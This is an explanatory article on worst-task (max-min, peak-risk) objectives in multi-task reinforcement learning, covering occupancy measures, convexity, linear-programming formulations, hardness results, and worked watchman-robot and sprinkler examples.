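# Training one agent for its worst task: peak-risk objectives in multi-task reinforcement learning

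## What does it mean to judge one policy by its worst task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The agent may be a program that steers a robot, plays a game or writes text. In multi-task reinforcement learning, a single agent has several tasks, each with its own reward.

Researchers usually train a multi-task agent to do well on average. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) gives the standard objective for k tasks as the mean (J₁ + … + J_k)/k, where J_i is the agent's expected score on task i. The paper also notes that an agent can reach a high mean by excelling at the easy tasks while doing poorly at others. Suppose there are ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. An agent that scores 100 on nine tasks and 0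 on the tenth has a mean of 90, so it ranks above an agent that scores 85 on all ten. That ranking may be right if the tasks are video games, but it is probably wrong if the task with a score of 0 is braking.

A worst-task objective judges each agent by its lowest task score, so the agent with the steady 85 wins. Papers also call this the max-min objective, because it maximises a minimum. The idea is simple, but computing with it takes some standard techniques, and it is easy to confuse with several other things called the worst case.

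### States, actions and return

The agent's world is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s,a) sets the agent's reward at each step, and the first state of each run is drawn from a starting distribution ξ. The agent acts according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

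A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts as about 0.11 today. A policy's return is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. In the basic setting, each task is a reward function, and all tasks share the same states, actions and transition probabilities.

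For example, a watchman robot guards two rooms and starts in the left one. At each step it can stay or move to the other room, and both actions always succeed. Task 1 gives 1 point for every step that begins in the left room, and task 2 gives 2 points for every step that begins in the right room. The discount factor γ is 0.8. The robot's policy is to stay in the left room with probability 3/4 at each step and never leave the right room once it gets there.

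### The occupancy measure

One could work out the robot's two returns by following it through time, once for each task. It is more useful to record how much time the policy spends doing what, and to bring in the rewards afterwards. That record is the occupancy measure, written λ:

λ(s,a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(the state at step t is s and the action is a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

It is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. For the watchman the sum is easy. The robot is still in the left room at step t with probability 0.75^t, so its discounted time there is the sum of (0.8 × 0.75)^t = 0.6^t, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. It stays on three quarters of those occasions and moves on the rest:

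- λ(left, stay) = 1.875
- λ(left, move) = 0.625
- λ(right, stay) = 2.5
- λ(right, move) = 0

The entries add up to 5, which is 1/(1 − γ), as they do for every policy in every world with this discount factor. Multiplying them by 1 − γ = 0.2 turns them into shares of discounted time. The watchman spends half of its discounted time in each room.

The return is now a weighted sum. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one multiplies the reward for each state and action by the discounted time spent on it and adds the products:

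⟨λ, r⟩ = Σ λ(s,a) · r(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of two lists of numbers. Task 1 gives a reward of 1 for both actions in the left room, so its return is 1.875 + 0.625 = 2.5. Task 2 gives a reward of 2 in the right room, so its return is 2 × 2.5 = 5. Both returns come from the same λ, because the occupancy measure does not depend on the rewards. This makes it useful for multi-task problems, since the return on each task can be computed from one λ and that task's rewards.

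Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The discounted time in a state has to come from somewhere, either from runs that start there or from runs that arrive from elsewhere:

Σ λ(s′,a) over a = ξ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · λ(s,a) over s and a, for every state s′.

For the right room the left side is 2.5. On the other side, no run starts there, and the arrivals come to 0.8 × (0.625 + 2.5) = 2.5, as they should. A list that passes this test in every state belongs to a real policy, and one can read the policy back off it:

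π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σ λ(s,a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

In the left room this gives a probability of 1.875/2.5 = 3/4 for staying, the same as in the original policy. The formula is undefined only in states that the policy never visits, where it would divide zero by zero. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the action probabilities in those states can be set arbitrarily. So one can search over occupancy measures instead of policies and convert the best one into a policy at the end.

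### Peak risk

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020) made this switch in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* to define risk in a new way. Older work mostly measured a policy's risk on the cumulative reward, using quantities such as its variance or its bad tail. This causes a computational problem because ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle can fail when a risk measure replaces the expectation, and a plan that looks best today may then prescribe an action that no longer looks best when the time comes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining risk as a function ρ(λ) of the occupancy measure. They call such a function a "caution" risk.

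Peak risk is one of their examples. Take several risk functions f₁, …, f_m, each of which maps an occupancy measure to a number, with higher meaning worse. The peak risk is the largest of them:

ρ(λ) = max over j of f_j(λ).

What this means depends on the functions one puts in, and Zhang and colleagues offer two choices.

The first is exposure to danger. Someone designates sets of states S₁, …, S_m as dangerous in advance, and f_j(λ) = λ(S_j) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in the j-th set. This share already includes the factor 1 − γ, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the right room were a danger region, the watchman's exposure to it would be 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. With several regions, ρ is the policy's largest exposure to any one of them. How well this measures danger needs separate discussion.

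The second choice gives the worst-task objective. Let r₁, …, r_m be the reward functions of m tasks in one environment, and let f_j(λ) = −⟨λ, r_j⟩, the return on task j with its sign reversed. A low return is now a high risk, and the task with the highest risk is the one that the policy does worst. Hence

ρ(λ) = max over j of −⟨λ, r_j⟩ = −min over j of ⟨λ, r_j⟩.

The original paper has −ρ(λ) on the left-hand side of this formula, but the minus sign is a mistake. It contradicts the paper's definition of peak risk a few lines earlier. With the minus sign, ρ would equal the worst task's return, so an agent penalized for ρ would lose points for improving on its worst task. It would also contradict the paper's next remark, that ρ is convex, a property that makes the problem tractable.

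The watchman's returns of 2.5 and 5 give a peak risk of −2.5. The table compares that policy with three others, all of which stay in the right room once they reach it.

| In the left room, the robot… | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves at once | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 |
| stays with probability 3/4 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| stays with probability 7/8 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
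| always stays | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The policy in the first row has the highest possible mean, and the one in the third row has the highest possible return on its worst task. Let x be the discounted time spent in the left room, which can be anything from 1 to 5. The returns on the two tasks are x and 2(5 − x), and the smaller return is largest when the two are equal, at x = 10/3.

### The caution problem

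Zhang and colleagues do not propose to minimise risk and nothing else. Their full problem has an ordinary reward as well, and a price c > 0 on risk:

maximise ⟨λ, r⟩ − c·ρ(λ)

over all λ that are non-negative and satisfy the balance condition above. (They also write out the condition that λ sums to 1/(1 − γ), which the balance condition already implies.) For the starting distribution they take the uniform one, with probability 1/|S| for each of the |S| states. Their main text prints 1/(|S||A|) by mistake, which does not sum to one over the states, while their algorithm has the right value. A uniform start has a small practical benefit: the policy visits every state, so the recipe for recovering it from λ never divides by zero.

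In the two-room example, the weight c determines whether the robot lingers in the left room. If r is the average of the two task rewards, the agent maximises its mean return plus c times its worst return. Compared with leaving at once, each extra unit of discounted time in the left room earns 1 point on task 1 and loses 2 on task 2, so the mean falls by half a point. The worst return, which is task 1's, rises by a full point. Lingering therefore improves the objective if c is above 1/2, until the two returns are equal. Below 1/2, the robot leaves at once, as it would if it maximised the mean return alone. Above 1/2, it stays with probability 7/8, and raising c further changes nothing. In a larger problem, we should expect the policy to change at several values of c, but sudden jumps like this one are typical of problems built from linear pieces.

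The pure worst-task objective is the case with no separate reward term. Drop ⟨λ, r⟩, and the problem becomes

maximise, over λ, the minimum over j of ⟨λ, r_j⟩.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, formulate exactly this problem, with the same balance condition, but their motive is fairness among one agent's conflicting goals. A car, for example, should arrive soon and also keep its passengers safe. They observe that a weighted sum of returns gives no direct control over any single return, so one goal can do very badly under weights that looked sensible. Nobody can tell beforehand which weights will avoid this, because that depends on which combinations of returns are achievable.

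Another of the caution risks in the 2020 paper also covers several tasks, but it sets a required return b_j for each one. The risk is −Σ log(⟨λ, r_j⟩ − b_j), which grows without limit as any task's return falls towards its requirement. This suits someone who knows what return each task needs and knows that one policy can meet all the requirements. Peak risk doesn't use required returns. Minimizing it makes the lowest return as high as one policy can make it, but doesn't guarantee a particular level on any task.

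That paper covers peak risk in a few lines, and its experiments concern other caution risks. *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures* (2021), a shorter account by the same four researchers, keeps the caution problem but omits the peak-risk example. Most of what is known about worst-task training in practice comes from other groups, many of which work in a slightly different setting.

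The watchman does not know which task it faces, so it has one way of behaving, which is scored on both tasks. Corrado and colleagues instead append a task identifier to the state, so the policy can act differently in each task. They also let the tasks have different starting states and transition probabilities. The same notation covers this case if we treat each pair of state and task as one larger state and let r_j be nonzero only in the states that belong to task j. But the tasks now conflict for a different reason. An agent with a big enough lookup table could store the best policy for every task separately, and that table would be optimal for both the average and the worst task. The two objectives favor different policies when the tasks have to share something scarce, such as the capacity of one neural network or a limited amount of practice.

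### Other kinds of worst case

"Worst case" has at least three other established meanings in reinforcement learning, each involving a minimum or maximum over something other than a list of tasks.

A policy can have a good average return on a task and still occasionally have a terrible run. The common remedy is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is roughly the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.05 and a hundred equally likely runs, it is the mean of the worst five. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) uses this criterion to train a simulated car to turn across traffic and merge onto a highway, with a reward of −50 for a collision. At lower α, the car collided less but took longer, for example because it waited for a wider gap. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) applies CVaR at every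 step to the reward still to come. As α goes to zero, this becomes "Worst Path" learning, which maximises the lowest possible total reward. The worst-task objective takes the expectation within each task before comparing tasks, so a certain 10 points and a coin flip between 0 and 20 score the same. A policy with an excellent worst-task score may therefore still crash in one run in a thousand on every task.

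When the dynamics are uncertain, there is one task, but how the world will respond to the agent's actions is in doubt. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy in a simulator with adjustable parameters and maximises its return under the least favourable setting. Its motivating cases include a common controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly through manufacturing errors, and an arm whose mechanics change with age. This is robust control, and its objective is also a maximum over policies of a minimum over a set. But the set contains versions of the physics, and one policy has a different occupancy measure under each, so a single λ no longer determines all the scores. If a worst-task method lets its tasks differ in their dynamics, the two approaches become similar.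 They then differ mainly in the task identifier, since Tanabe and colleagues' controller receives no identifier for the arm it is driving.

Zhang and colleagues' peak risk is a maximum over tasks or regions, taken after exposure has been summed over time. With γ = 0.8, a single visit to a danger region at step 20 adds about 0.002 to the exposure, however bad that visit was. Other work takes the maximum over the steps of a run. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) maximise return subject to a limit on the highest cost the agent meets at any step. They argue that one severe violation can be catastrophic even when the total cost is small. In one of their tests, a cart balancing a pole must keep within one unit of the centre of its track, and a single large excursion breaks the limit however well the cart behaves otherwise. They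 also allow for uncertain dynamics, so their problem covers both the worst step and the worst dynamics. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) maximise the expected highest reward along a run. They have drug discovery in mind, where a search needs to find one excellent molecule and the mediocre ones along the way do not matter.

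## Why is this risk convex, and when is it not?

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Every local minimum of a convex function over a convex set is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that takes small downhill steps can't get stuck at a poor solution. Minimising peak risk is a convex problem of this kind if the agent may choose any occupancy measure of a single environment and each risk f_j is linear. When convexity fails, it is usually because the first condition doesn't hold.

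### The polytope of occupancy measures

With |S| states and |A| actions, an occupancy measure is a list of |S||A| non-negative numbers that satisfy the balance condition, one linear equation for each state. These equations also fix the sum of the numbers, so each number is bounded. The set of occupancy measures is therefore a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Such a region is called a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, such as a cube.

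The polytope is convex because if two lists satisfy the same linear equations, so does any weighted average of them. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) use "convex MDP" to mean the problem of minimising a convex function over this polytope. The worst-task problem is one example, and ordinary reinforcement learning, where the function is linear, is another.

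The watchman robot's occupancy measures have four entries and satisfy two equations, so they form a flat figure, which turns out to be a triangle. Each corner is a deterministic policy:

| The robot… | λ(left, stay) | λ(left, move) | λ(right, stay) | λ(right, move) | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always stays | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| moves once, then stays | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
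| moves at every step | 0 | 2.78 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 4.44 |

(There are four deterministic policies, but a robot that always stays in the left room never finds out what it would have done in the right one. Two of the four therefore share a corner.)

The average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a robot that tosses a fair coin before the run and follows one policy or the other to the end. Averaging the first two rows gives the entries 2.5, 0.5, 2 and 0, with returns of 3 and 4. The usual method for recovering a policy from an occupancy measure then gives a robot that, at each step in the left room, stays there with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. A run of this robot may look quite different from a run of the coin-tossing one, but the two have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return on every task.

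### A maximum of linear functions

Take two occupancy measures λ and μ and a weight θ between 0 and 1. For every j,

f_j(θλ + (1 − θ)μ) = θ·f_j(λ) + (1 − θ)·f_j(μ), because f_j is linear,

≤ θ·ρ(λ) + (1 − θ)·ρ(μ), because ρ is the largest of the f_j.

This holds for whichever j is largest on the left, so ρ(θλ + (1 − θ)μ) ≤ θ·ρ(λ) + (1 − θ)·ρ(μ).

That is the definition of convexity. The same proof covers a maximum of convex functions if "≤" replaces "=" in the first line. Zhang and colleagues need only the linear case, because both exposure to a danger region and the negative return on a task are linear in λ.

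For the worst-task objective, the inequality means that a mixture of two policies has a worst return at least as high as the average of their worst returns. The robot that always stays has a worst return of 0, and the one that moves once and then stays has a worst return of 1. Tossing a coin between them gives a worst return of 3, above the average of 0.5, because each policy does well on the task where the other does badly.

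Variance behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues' variance risk is the variance of the reward at a single time step, drawn according to the shares of discounted time λ̂ = (1 − γ)λ:

ρ(λ) = ⟨λ̂, R⟩ − ⟨λ̂, r⟩²,

where R(s,a) is the expected square of the reward. The first term is linear, but subtracting a square makes the function bend the wrong way. Suppose the watchman earns 1 in the left room and 0 in the right one, and spends a share p of its discounted time on the left. The variance is p(1 − p), and p can be anything from 0.2 to 1. Always staying (p = 1) has a variance of 0, and moving once and then staying (p = 0.2) has a variance of 0.16. A coin toss between them has p = 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, three times the average of the two. An algorithm that starts at p = 0.4 and reduces the variance in small steps will drift down to p = 0.2 and stop there, although p = 1 has no variance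 at all.

### The worst-task problem as a linear program

A minimum over tasks has kinks wherever the worst task changes, which looks awkward for an optimiser. The standard remedy, which Park and colleagues also use, is to introduce one extra unknown t for the worst return:

maximise t

subject to ⟨λ, r_j⟩ ≥ t for every task j,

the balance equation for every state,

and λ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

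At the optimum, t equals the lowest return, because otherwise one could raise t. The objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the program's size. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 tasks has 10,001 unknowns, which is routine. If the agent has a separate reward r and puts weight c on risk, the objective becomes ⟨λ, r⟩ + c·t and the constraints stay the same.

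The program requires the transition probabilities and every reward function. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has neither, so learning methods mostly work from the dual program instead.

Some optimal policy needs only a limited amount of randomness. The program has |S||A| + 1 unknowns, and at least one optimum lies at a corner of the feasible region (a "basic solution"), where at least |S||A| + 1 constraints hold with equality. The balance equations account for |S| of these, and the task constraints for at most m. The rest must be constraints λ(s,a) ≥ 0 that hold with equality, so at least |S||A| + 1 − |S| − m entries are zero and at most |S| + m − 1 are positive. Each state that the policy visits needs one positive entry for the action it takes there, which leaves at most m − 1 for additional actions across all states. The bound still holds if the policy never visits some states, because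 their balance equations can be left out of the count too.

So with m tasks, some optimal policy randomises at most m − 1 times, counting a random choice among three actions in one state as two randomisations. With one task the bound is zero, which is why ordinary reinforcement learning always has a deterministic optimal policy. With ten tasks and a million states, some optimal policy randomises in at most nine states. The bound counts only the tasks tied for the lowest return, so if three of the ten are tied at such a corner, two randomisations are enough.

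The bound holds for some optimal policy, but not for all of them. The watchman's best worst-task return is 10/3, and every occupancy measure with 10/3 units of time in the left room achieves it. These measures form a line segment across the triangle. The policy at one end stays in the left room with probability 7/8 and never leaves the right room. The policy at the other end stays in the left room with probability 3/8 and always leaves the right room. Each randomises in only one room, as the bound allows for two tasks. The policies in between randomise in both rooms and achieve the same worst-task return.

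None of these policies needs memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) recounts earlier proofs that memoryless policies are enough for the best trade-offs among several objectives, and notes that the linear description is straightforward for discounted rewards but less so for long-run averages. But in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) find that an agent may need both randomness and memory when it must satisfy several conditions on its whole path, each with at least a given probability.

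### Convex in the occupancy measure, but not in the policy

The problem is convex in λ, but not in the action probabilities that an agent might adjust to learn. Suppose an agent chooses "go" in the first state with probability p, then "take" in the second with probability q, and gets a reward of 1 only if it does both. The return is γpq, so the loss is proportional to −pq. At (p, q) = (0, 0), −pq is 0, and at (1, 1) it is −1. Convexity would require a value of at most −1/2 at the midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), but the value there is −1/4.

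In terms of λ, the same return is λ(second state, take), a single entry of the list. The product pq appears only because the agent reaches the second state through the first. Policies and occupancy measures also average differently in the watchman example. Averaging the policies "always stay" and "move once, then stay" gives a robot that stays in the left room with probability 1/2, whereas averaging their occupancy measures gives one that stays there with probability 5/6.

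The literature calls this hidden convexity: a loss that is not convex in the variables the algorithm adjusts, but becomes convex after a change of variables. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, write such a loss as F(x) = H(c(x)), where H is convex and c is an invertible map. Here x is the policy and c(x) is its occupancy measure. They also require a constant μ > 0 such that

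‖c(x) − c(y)‖ ≥ μ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

In other words, two policies that differ must also differ, in proportion, in what they do over time. Under this condition and some smoothness, every stationary point (a point with no first-order improvement in any direction) is a global minimum. Because H is convex, the loss falls along the straight line from the current policy's occupancy measure to the best policy's. The condition on μ ensures that a short step along this line is also a short step in the policy, so any policy that isn't optimal has an improving direction, which gradient methods can find without computing c. The result also covers losses with kinks, such as the worst-task loss.

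The "go" and "take" example violates the condition. At p = 0 the agent never reaches the second state, so changing q has no effect on the occupancy measure. The derivatives of pq are q and p, which are both zero at (0, 0), so a gradient method that starts there stays at the worst possible policy. Fatkhullin and colleagues give a simpler example, the function −x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Substituting u = x² makes it linear, but gradient descent on x stays at 0 if it starts there.

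One solution is to start some runs in every state. If half of the runs in the example begin in the second state, the return becomes (q + γpq)/2, so raising q from (0, 0) immediately increases the return. Once q is above zero, raising p increases it too. This is a second use for the uniform starting distribution in Zhang and colleagues' paper. However, the agent's score then depends partly on runs from states where no real run would begin.

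Even when the condition holds, convergence may be slow. Fatkhullin and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed for an error of ε has a leading term that grows like 1/(μ⁴ε³), so halving μ multiplies that term by 16. μ is small whenever some policy makes a state hard to reach. They also cite a hidden-convex function with a single minimum on which any descent method, from a certain starting point, needs exponentially many steps in the dimension to reduce the value by 75%. That function doesn't come from reinforcement learning, but it shows that descent can be slow even without bad local minima.

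### Tasks with different dynamics and no label

The linear program has one λ because all tasks share one environment. If the tasks differ in their transition probabilities and the agent can't observe which task it faces, each environment i has its own polytope and its own occupancy measure λ_i. The agent has a single policy, so the ratio λ_i(s,a)/Σ λ_i(s,a′) has to be the same in every environment that visits state s. Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, and the set of solutions is no longer convex. If the state includes a task label, the feasible set is a polytope again.

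A two-step game shows the damage. In world 1, pressing button A at the start takes the agent to a second state, where pressing A again earns 1 point. Pressing B in either state ends the run with no points. World 2 is the same with the buttons swapped. The agent sees which state it is in but not which world. If it presses A with probability p at the start and q in the second state, its expected scores are pq in world 1 and (1 − p)(1 − q) in world 2. Always pressing A scores (1, 0), and always pressing B scores (0, 1). The average of these scores is (1/2, 1/2), but the highest expected score a memoryless policy can guarantee in both worlds is 1/4, at p = q = 1/2.

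An agent that tosses one coin before the run and sticks with the result gets 1/2 in each world. In a shared environment, one could convert that coin toss into a memoryless policy with the same returns. Here the conversion gives a different policy in each world, but the agent must use the same policy in both.

In larger problems the loss of convexity makes the best policy hard to compute. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard with only two transition models, even though computing the worst-case cost of a *given* policy is easy. (NP-hard means that an efficient algorithm would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.) The proof starts from the partition problem: given whole numbers w₁, …, w_n, can one divide them into two groups with equal sums? Li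 builds a process with n stages and two left-or-right choices per stage. If the agent goes left with probabilities p_t and q_t at stage t, the expected costs are

Σ p_t(w_t + q_t) in world 1 and Σ (1 − p_t)(w_t + 1 − q_t) in world 2.

The two costs add up to Σ w_t plus a penalty of Σ [p_t·q_t + (1 − p_t)(1 − q_t)]. The penalty is zero only when, at every stage, the agent is certain to go left in one choice and right in the other. So the larger cost is at least half of Σ w_t, and it equals half only if the agent never randomises and its choices divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Finding the best policy therefore determines whether such a division exists, which is the partition question.

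Li also gives a small example with a bad local optimum. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0, and every small change to its action probabilities makes it worse, but another policy has a worst-case cost of −1. A gradient method that starts close to the first policy will settle there. Assuming that every policy has a unique worst world would be a restrictive way to avoid this. Li shows that, with finitely many worlds, the assumption forces the same world to be worst for every policy, so the other worlds never affect the worst-case cost.

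The worst-case criterion is only part of the difficulty, because maximizing the average is also hard when one memoryless policy must act in environments that respond differently. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) cite earlier proofs that finding the policy with the best weighted average over several models is NP-hard, for both finite and infinite horizons. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that getting within a factor of 7/8 + ε of the best average reward is also NP-hard, for any ε > 0. In its construction, each environment represents one clause of a logical formula, each state a variable, and each action a choice of true or false. The agent succeeds in an environment if its choices make that clause true. Choosing every action by a fair coin already satisfies a clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm can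 reliably do much better than coin tossing, unless P = NP.

In Li's process, an agent that remembers where its first choice led knows which world it is in and can avoid nearly all later costs. But planning with memory is also hard. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) classifies worst-environment problems over a fixed number of steps by their complexity. With full memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working space. If the policy may depend only on the current observation and the time, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of problems that reduce to this one lies between NP and PSPACE.

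The same paper gives a counterpart to the m − 1 bound. With n environments, some optimal policy draws one of at most n deterministic policies before the run and follows it throughout. These deterministic policies may use memory. If the agent receives no observations, each of them is a fixed sequence of actions, and a larger memory makes planning *easier*. An agent with at least n memory states can remember which sequence it drew, and the problem is only NP-complete. If memory is limited to any fixed fraction of n below one, the problem is again as hard as the polynomial systems. Bordais and Raskin give an algorithm that approximates the worst-case value over hidden environments. It needs exponential space in general, compared with doubly exponential space for earlier procedures, and only polynomial space if the probabilities in the input are written in unary.

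Li attributes the hardness to the adversary having to pick one transition model before the run and keep it. If the adversary may instead pick a new model at every step, the problem changes, but one can again plan backwards one step at a time, and the computation is efficient for convex sets of models. This might describe the danger fairly for a robot whose joints loosen unpredictably. It is too pessimistic for a list of separate tasks, because the worst case then includes runs that switch from one task's physics to another's halfway through.

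### Only deterministic policies

Even when the tasks share an environment, the problem can fail to be convex if the agent isn't allowed to randomise. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the achievable combinations of returns, under safety constraints, form a convex polytope, and points out that this relies on allowing all randomised policies. An engineer might forbid randomising so that a controller always does the same thing in the same situation. The agent can then use only the corners of the polytope, and a set of separate corners is not convex.

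Restricting the watchman to deterministic policies lowers its best achievable worst return slightly, from 3.33 to 2.78. The best deterministic policy moves at every step. The loss is larger in an example from Park and colleagues, which has a single state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two tasks. The best deterministic policy always takes the third action and gets 1 per step on each task. Choosing between the first two actions with a fair coin gets an average of 1.5 per step on each.

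This need for randomness also means that no ordinary reward function can fully replace the worst-task objective. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. Zahavy and colleagues use this fact to show that, for some convex objectives, no reward function has the same set of optimal policies as the objective.

The computation gets harder too. A simplified version of Li's partition argument works in a single environment with two cost functions. At stage t the agent presses one of two buttons. The left button costs w_t on task 1 and nothing on task 2, and the right button does the reverse. A deterministic policy divides the numbers into two groups, and its worst cost is the larger group's sum, so finding the best one is again NP-hard. Randomisation makes the problem trivial, and by the m − 1 bound one random choice is enough. The agent presses left until the next press would take the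 running total past half of the full sum, tosses a suitably weighted coin to choose the button at that stage, and presses right from then on.

Switching rooms at fixed times can partly replace flipping a coin. A watchman that starts each of its first five steps in the left room and spends the rest of the run in the right one has returns of 3.36 and 3.28. Its worst return is therefore within 2% of the optimum, without any randomness. Further switches can close the remaining gap. But such a policy depends on the time as well as the state, so the engineer's controller would no longer do the same thing every time it was in the same room.

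### Neural networks

The polytope contains the occupancy measure of every possible policy. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, and the occupancy measures of those it can represent need not form a convex set. Suppose the watchman robot can't tell the two rooms apart, so it must stay with the same probability in both. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the robot's occupancy measure traces a curve through the triangle from one corner to another, and the robot can't reach the points on the straight line between those corners. This restriction does no harm here, because the curve happens to cross the segment of optimal policies when the robot stays with probability 3/4.

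The network may be unable to tell the "go" and "take" agent's two states apart. If so, and if the useful action is "left" in the first state and "right" in the second, the return is γp(1 − p). This is at most γ/4, whereas a policy that distinguished the states would get γ.

Even if a large network can represent every policy that matters, training it is not a convex problem. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) note that the map from a network's parameters to the occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so common deep methods search for a local optimum whatever the objective. They conclude that a nonlinear objective doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder for these methods, which have no global guarantee even for an ordinary reward. Their argument assumes that the objective is differentiable in λ. The worst-task objective is not differentiable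 where two tasks tie for last place, and its optimum often lies at such a tie, as the watchman's does. A smoothed maximum, such as the one that Li, Shu and their co-authors use, is differentiable at ties but changes the objective slightly.

Zahavy and colleagues reduce a convex problem to a sequence of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. They say that similar guarantees might hold for a neural network with enough capacity, but they don't claim that this would be efficient. Their method returns an average of the occupancy measures from its successive steps. Even if no single network can represent this average, one can achieve it by storing several trained networks and picking one at random before each run. Allowing such mixtures makes the set of achievable occupancy measures convex, but the agent used in any given run may be very bad at some task.

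## How does the worst-task policy differ from the average-reward policy?

A sprinkler stands between two fields. At each step it can water the north field, water the south field, or split its water between them. Task 1 pays for water on the north field and task 2 for water on the south field. The pump is stronger to the north and splitting wastes water, so the payoffs are uneven:

| Action | Task 1 (north) | Task 2 (south) | Mean | Worst |
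|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water north | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Water south | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Watering does not change the sprinkler's situation, so this world has a single state. Returns here are per step, meaning the discounted return times 1 − γ.

An agent trained on the average waters north at every step. Its mean return is 2, the highest possible, but the south field gets no water. If the sprinkler instead waters north with probability p and south otherwise, the returns are 4p and 2(1 − p). The lower return is highest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 4/3. With weight 1/3 on the north task and 2/3 on the south task, watering either field scores 4/3 and splitting scores 1, so no policy has a weighted average above 4/3. The lower of two returns never exceeds their weighted average, so no policy can raise the worst-task return above 4/3.

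The worst-task policy lowers the mean reward per step from 2 to 4/3, a drop of one third. This example is modelled on one in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), which adapted it from earlier work. Park and colleagues took their example with payoffs of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) from the same survey. There, tossing a fair coin between the first two actions also gives the highest possible mean, so protecting the worst task doesn't reduce the average reward, whereas it does with the sprinkler's uneven payoffs.

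### The need to randomise

If the sprinkler must do the same thing at every step, the highest worst-task return it can get is 1, by splitting. Randomising raises that to 4/3. With two tasks, the worst-task agent needs at most one random choice, while the average-reward agent needs none.

Randomising may be inappropriate for some decisions. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a policy that decides a patient's treatment. As with the watchman robot, a fixed schedule can often replace randomising. Roijers and colleagues show that with their payoffs, alternating between the first two actions beats the third on both tasks if γ is above 0.5. A sprinkler that repeats the cycle south, north, south has returns of 1.31 and 1.34 when γ = 0.8, close to the optimum. But a schedule needs repeated decisions, and a doctor may choose a patient's treatment only once.

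### Equal returns and wasted reward

The sprinkler's two returns came out equal because, while one task is strictly the worst, the agent can raise the minimum by improving that task at the expense of the others, if such a trade is possible. It can continue until another task is just as bad. In Park and colleagues' traffic-light simulation, where each of four roads has its own return, the standard deviation across the roads was 175 under worst-task training and 937 under average-reward training.

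Returns stay unequal when the agent can't improve its return on the worst task any further. Suppose the sprinkler gets a better nozzle, which adds a fourth action with rewards (3, 2). No action gives more than 2 on task 2, so using the nozzle at every step is optimal, with returns of 3 and 2. Making them equal would only lower the return for the north field. Park and colleagues give a similar example, a maze with one item of one type and three of another. An agent that collects everything scores 1 and 3, and leaving two items behind would equalize the scores without raising the lower one.

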